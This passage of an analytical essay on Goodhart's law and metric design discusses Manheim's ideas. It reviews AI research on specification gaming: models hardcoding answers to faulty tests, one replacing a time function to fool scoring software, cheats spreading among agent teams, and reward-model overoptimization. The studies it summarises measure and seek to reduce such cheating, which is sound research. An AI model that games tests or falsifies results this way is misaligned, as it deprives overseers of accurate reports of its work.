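In a later review, Krakovna wrote that she still endorsed the mapping but now thought such exercises less valuable, because it had drawn so little discussion. Others have continued to use the taxonomy without the mapping. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II* (2025), a long post on a company blog, opens with the four types and then looks for them in simple mathematical models, toy environments and language models that reason before they answer. It uses the taxonomy to connect the toy cases with the behaviour of large models, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) and outright tampering.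 Other researchers want a different classification. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025) presents a scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis that builds on an earlier set of causal diagrams and aims to cover the causes of Goodhart problems comprehensively.

### What Manheim's later work keeps

Manheim's papers on metric design turn the essay's diagnosis into a procedure. Before listing possible measurements, designers should ask who will use the metric, whom it will affect and whose goals matter, and then what it is for, both immediately and in the longer term. They should note what each measurement leaves out, imagine how people will game the metric, and set a date for reviewing it.

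Manheim's best illustration of the essay's thesis, the h-index, appears only in the 2023 version. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the index in 2005 as a measure of a scientist's output. It is the largest number h for which h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 50, 6, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, and would still have 3 if the most cited paper had only 3 citations. Hirsch recommended the index partly because it was easy to find in a citation database. Manheim calls scientific output "woefully underspecified and essentially incoherent as a goal", yet universities use the h-index and similar metrics in decisions about tenure and funding. He adds that datasets and software earn fewer citations than their importance deserves, and that researchers who want tenure do better to keep their data private for future papers than to publish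 it.

This is a stronger case than the essay's own examples, because the vague goal, the convenient number and the distorted behaviour are all visible in a real institution. It still doesn't show that a clearer goal would have weakened the metric.

The essay had little to say about gaming beyond recommending a mission. The later papers offer several defences, each with a cost:

- **Diversification.** If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and sport count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them helps. But more tests don't help if students can cheat on all of them.
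- **Secrecy.** A secret metric tends to leak as people see who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for one that managers use once and then replace, like the questions in an exam.
- **Randomization.** If a coin toss decides whether a measure will count, an employee who could gain a £100 bonus by gaming it gains only £50 on average. Honest employees face the same coin toss and may think it unfair.
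- **Rules set afterwards.** Managers can wait to see the results before deciding which measures to count, and throw out any that people have gamed. This gives managers room for favouritism, so Manheim suggests leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party.

He also suggests rewarding people for reaching a fixed standard, so they have less reason to push a metric to extremes. But a limit can itself become a target. When regulators capped the hours flight crews could work, airlines began scheduling them as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim thinks the crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

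The idea of mission is gone from the 2023 paper, which doesn't cite Wilson. The closest thing to it is Manheim's warning that rewards can discourage people who already care about their work. He supports this with studies by Imran Rasul and colleagues, which found that civil servants were more effective when they had more autonomy.

### The essay as a parable for AI

Manheim ends the 2023 paper by saying that people or systems will exploit poorly designed metrics, whether the metrics apply to employees or are built into machine learning algorithms. In the 2020 acknowledgements, he says that his work on multi-agent AI systems, which MIRI had prompted, spurred much of his thinking about human organisations.

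The essay explains one part of specification gaming well, namely why designers choose the objectives they do. A developer with only a rough idea of good behaviour will be tempted to reward whatever a computer can score. The boat is a less convincing example of this, because completing a lap is about as easy to detect as hitting a block. Its designers wrongly assumed that rewarding the boat for hitting blocks would lead it to complete laps.

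Two participants in a discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* disagree about whether measurable goals win out in general. One argues that such goals are easier to pursue, so organisations that pursue them tend to outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. The other replies that this holds only where success depends on people who watch the metrics, and that an organisation that optimizes for looking right will lose where success depends on reality. In most of the examples in Manheim's essay, success depends on people's impressions, such as when employees need to impress managers or a Twitter account needs to impress its readers.

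The essay's remedy is harder to transfer to AI systems, because a mission needs staff who can share it. AI companies could still apply the remedy to the people who choose the objectives. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, also direct their advice at people. They recommend using several metrics together, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving those whom a system will affect most.

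Neither Manheim nor Krakovna and Kumar propose giving an AI system a mission. Approval-direction, in which an agent chooses the action it expects its overseer to approve of most, is the closest of the solutions that Krakovna and Kumar list. It resembles Wilson's description of staff who act as their head would have acted. But Krakovna and Kumar include it to remove the incentive for tampering, and the agent only needs to predict its overseer's approval, whereas Wilson's staff share their head's purpose.

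## Is the vague goal or the strong metric to blame?

Manheim blames the combination of a vague goal and a strong metric. That leaves open whether someone with a vague goal has anything definite to lose, whether a clear goal would protect them, and how much damage the metric does.

### Is there a true goal to miss?

Anyone who says that a metric has failed needs a standard for judging the results. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that any such standard, examined closely, has Goodhart problems of its own. In a formal example, a cautious strategy can earn more money than one that maximizes a faulty model, but whoever uses the example has already accepted money as the one true target. Kaj_Sotala brought the argument to LessWrong in August 2020 with the post *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, and Manheim joined the discussion below it.

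Brendan Long, another commenter, thought the argument skipped a step. In his example, a donor chooses a COVID-19 charity by its effect on official case numbers, and the charity spends the money bribing people not to report cases. The donor's goal, fewer actual cases by a method the donor would accept, is still well defined but impossible to measure. Kaj_Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for will probably reach one that isn't well defined.

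Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, went further, saying that someone who writes down a "true goal" beside a proxy has probably written down "two different proxies of differing quality". They can keep looking for better proxies or try to manage without an explicit function. Demski conceded that Goodhart's law is more specifically about measurable proxies, which nostalgebraist's post doesn't really address.

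Manheim returned to his term "underspecified goals", writing that the true goal often doesn't clearly exist and may not be coherent. Until someone fixes that, he wrote, "the problem isn't really Goodhart". His example is a child in a candy shop who has one dollar and wants everything. He predicts a tantrum whatever the child buys, because no metric for choosing will make the child happy.

In the earlier example, the five working styles had true values of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, so the metric failed when it led an employee to choose the fifth style, E. Suppose the company's goal can also be read as valuing the styles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Then E is the best choice and the metric is perfect. On Long's view, one reading can be correct even if the company can't measure it. On Demski's view, both readings are proxies. If the managers keep switching between the readings, they are in the child's position,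 and a new metric won't help.

Still, some choices are easier to defend than others. A comes last on both readings, so even an unsettled goal can rule out some options. D is worth 5 on one reading and 4 on the other, while E is worth 2 or 5, so a company that can't decide between the readings has a good reason to prefer D.

Another commenter, Dagon, suggested that human goals might be coherent but complex, with millions or billions of terms, and doubted that anyone could tell such goals from incoherent ones. Manheim replied that fitting a complex model to an incoherent system predicts nothing. He was certain that groups are incoherent, and cited Arrow's theorem. It shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent result while meeting a few basic fairness conditions.

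In his 2020 comment, Manheim narrowed his earlier claim. He had called people without a clear goal "very susceptible to Goodhart's law" in the Ribbonfarm essay, but in the comment he placed incoherent goals outside the law. The term "underspecified" had covered both unstated goals, like his own on Twitter, and incoherent ones, like the child's.

Before introducing a metric, an organisation could test whether it has a real but unstated goal. Its managers could each rank a set of concrete outcomes, then rank them again some weeks later with the descriptions reworded. Stable rankings that mostly agree would suggest that such a goal exists. If the rankings changed with the wording, or the managers contradicted one another, Manheim's diagnosis of an underspecified goal would fit better.

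### Does a clear goal stop gaming?

The essay's remedy assumes that people who understand a goal are less likely to abandon it for a metric. Researchers have tested a similar assumption on AI models by giving them programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. The researchers knew exactly what they wanted, so their experiments show whether communicating a goal prevents gaming, but not what happens when the person in charge hasn't decided on a goal.

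In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that models such as OpenAI's o3 had cheated in ordinary evaluations, in one case by replacing the time function to trick the scoring software. After such reports, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a controlled test for cheating, described in *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing programming problems and either changed the answer that one test expected or added a second test that contradicted the first. No correct program can pass the altered tests, so any model that passes must have cheated. The models could see the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure.

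OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software and had one altered test, even though it was instructed to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered test.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. The loosest version told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. When a second version left out the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on short problems with contradictory tests. The strictest version told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems but made much less difference on the software repairs.

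Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, offer the best evidence for Manheim's view. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker required it to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if it rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, without saying which took priority.

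Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while the other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of theirs. In 97% of the cheating episodes, the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34% it described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Ozer and Nti then added a passage giving the specification priority. In the next 280 attempts, none of the seven models cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 279.

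| Experiment | Model | Cheating with looser instructions | Cheating with stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | Five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% |

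The original instructions in Ozer and Nti's experiment resemble Manheim's underspecified goal, since they named two aims without ranking them, and most of the models chose the one a computer could score. The added passage ranked the aims, but it also told models not to fit their code to the faulty test and said they could report the conflict, which gave them an honest way to finish. Such an option can greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on software repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Ozer and Nti added the condition with this passage after the planned experiment and treat it as exploratory.

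Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models received the same ones and followed the specification. Training matters too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful reasoning, using eight settings, including one in which a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, though the instructions were the same. Telling models not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming to near zero in the sales setting but had less effect in programming. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because a developer won't know every exploit in advance.

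Repeated failure may be another cause. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, this activity rose in the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made Qwen cheat less, but reducing it further led Qwen to interpret failed tests as passes. In another model, the pattern didn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. An exploratory analysis by Ozer and Nti is compatible with these results. Telling models that they had failed repeatedly raised cheating from 68% to 86% across three models, while threatening them with shutdown had no effect.

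### When one agent sees another cheat

A mathematical conjecture written in a formal language is about as clear as a goal can be. Google DeepMind researchers gave 71 such conjectures to 100 AI agents, and one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. According to tbreak, a technology news site, fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through the agents' shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, complained and boycotted the task.

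*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such cheating spreads. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, on problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions clearly prohibited every agent from modifying or bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. They also gave agents an honest alternative, which was to write "ABORT" with an explanation if the task was impossible.

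Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence. The rule was the same in both cases, but the added sentence stated more plainly what the metric rewarded. This supports Manheim's claim that a metric is powerful because it is easy to state.

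When the team's shared record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, since agents copied identical code more often when it was labeled as accepted. But the record also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct program failed, which may be why even rejected cheats spread.

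Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

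In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading, even though no submission was labeled "accepted". The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. No agents cheated on the networks' second problem, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

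These results complicate the essay's remedy. Mission in Wilson's sense depends on a shared understanding of what the organisation wants, but Vaid's agents seem to have inferred what was wanted from what the system accepted, even though a written rule forbade it. If people behave similarly, a company can't protect its mission by stating it clearly while still rewarding work that violates it. But the comparison with people is only suggestive, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test.

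An experiment that varied the goal and the metric separately would come closer to settling the dispute. Some agents would be told precisely what the work was for and others would get a loose description, while the list of forbidden shortcuts and the option to report a problem would be the same for everyone. To strengthen the metric, half of each group would also be told that work would be accepted if it passed the tests. Manheim's account predicts that the clearer description would reduce gaming more among the agents given the stronger metric. His claim was about employees, so testing it would require running the experiment with them as well.

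### Does the goal come loose or get worse?

The essay attributes to Goodhart the view that the correlation between metric and goal "doesn't reverse, it simply collapses". Dagon made the same distinction in 2020. But Manheim's Twitter screenshots lost him readers, which looks more like a reversal.

A metric can make things worse even when its overall correlation with value stays positive, because the correlation describes the whole set of options and the damage depends on which one someone ends up with. Among the five working styles, score and value are positively correlated, yet an employee who moves from D to E lowers the value from 5 to 2.

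Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this directly in 2022. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained a proxy on its judgements and optimized against the proxy. They then tracked the gold score as the language model moved further from its starting point. The score first rose roughly as the square root of that distance and then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

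Aouad and colleagues added the amount of information behind the proxy. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt, and K is how far the trained model may move from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average improvement in the gold score can't exceed

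σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If σ and p are both 1, a thousand comparisons limit the improvement to about 3.9, however hard anyone optimizes. A million comparisons raise the limit only to about 5.4. In experiments with a large gold model and smaller proxies, a law of this general form fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

In the formula, the limit on improvement depends on both optimization pressure and information about the goal. While K is the smaller term, more optimization can help. Once the logarithm is smaller, only more information about the goal can raise the limit. That is close to Manheim's advice to strengthen the goal, but M measures how much the proxy's training data reveal about a goal that already exists. The gold model gives every answer a definite score, so the goal isn't vague like that of the child in the candy shop. The formula also sets only an upper limit.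 It explains why improvement stops, but the evidence that the score then falls comes from the experiments.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple exception. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Other proxies can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A proxy score can also rise without a matching change in performance. In one case, a prompt change raised a system's score for matching the expected reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting it to imitate the wording, but did not make it more precise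 at identifying defects.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off than before. Neth uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world but the proxy counts only some of them. Every feature uses up limited resources, and anything spent on the uncounted features could go towards the counted ones. Maximizing the proxy therefore pushes all the uncounted features to their lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications will eventually stop spending time on making them significant.

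Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition for harm is that the states which are affordable and at least as good as any chosen level form a closed and bounded set. Neth finds this too weak in one way, because it guarantees harm only if the uncounted features can fall far enough, and too strong in another, because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacements:

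- **Minimal Balance.** In every best achievable state, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, but may still improve on the present.
- **Actual Balance.** Some uncounted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state that minimizes it is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

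Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Their total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best achievable total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether optimization makes things worse depends on how high the total was at the start.

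Neither condition requires the precise numerical goal that nostalgebraist doubted. Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. Actual Balance needs an ordering of states from worse to better, but Neth allows some pairs of states to be left unranked. A company could therefore know that a metric had harmed it without being able to rank every possible outcome. But Neth's results cover only where optimization eventually leads, not how long the harm would take to appear.

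Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving, which Manheim had on Twitter. It fails when the damage appears late, when something else is causing the decline, or when people can't agree on what "worse" means.

To find out whether a real metric has merely stopped helping or has done harm, an organisation would need a record of how well it met the goal before it introduced the metric, and a way to keep checking that didn't affect anyone's rewards. A department could ask outside readers to judge a random sample of its papers each year without telling them when the papers appeared. If the count rose and quality stayed level, the count would no longer be tracking quality, as Manheim described. If quality fell below its original level, and similar departments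 that didn't reward the count saw no such fall, the metric would probably have made the goal worse.
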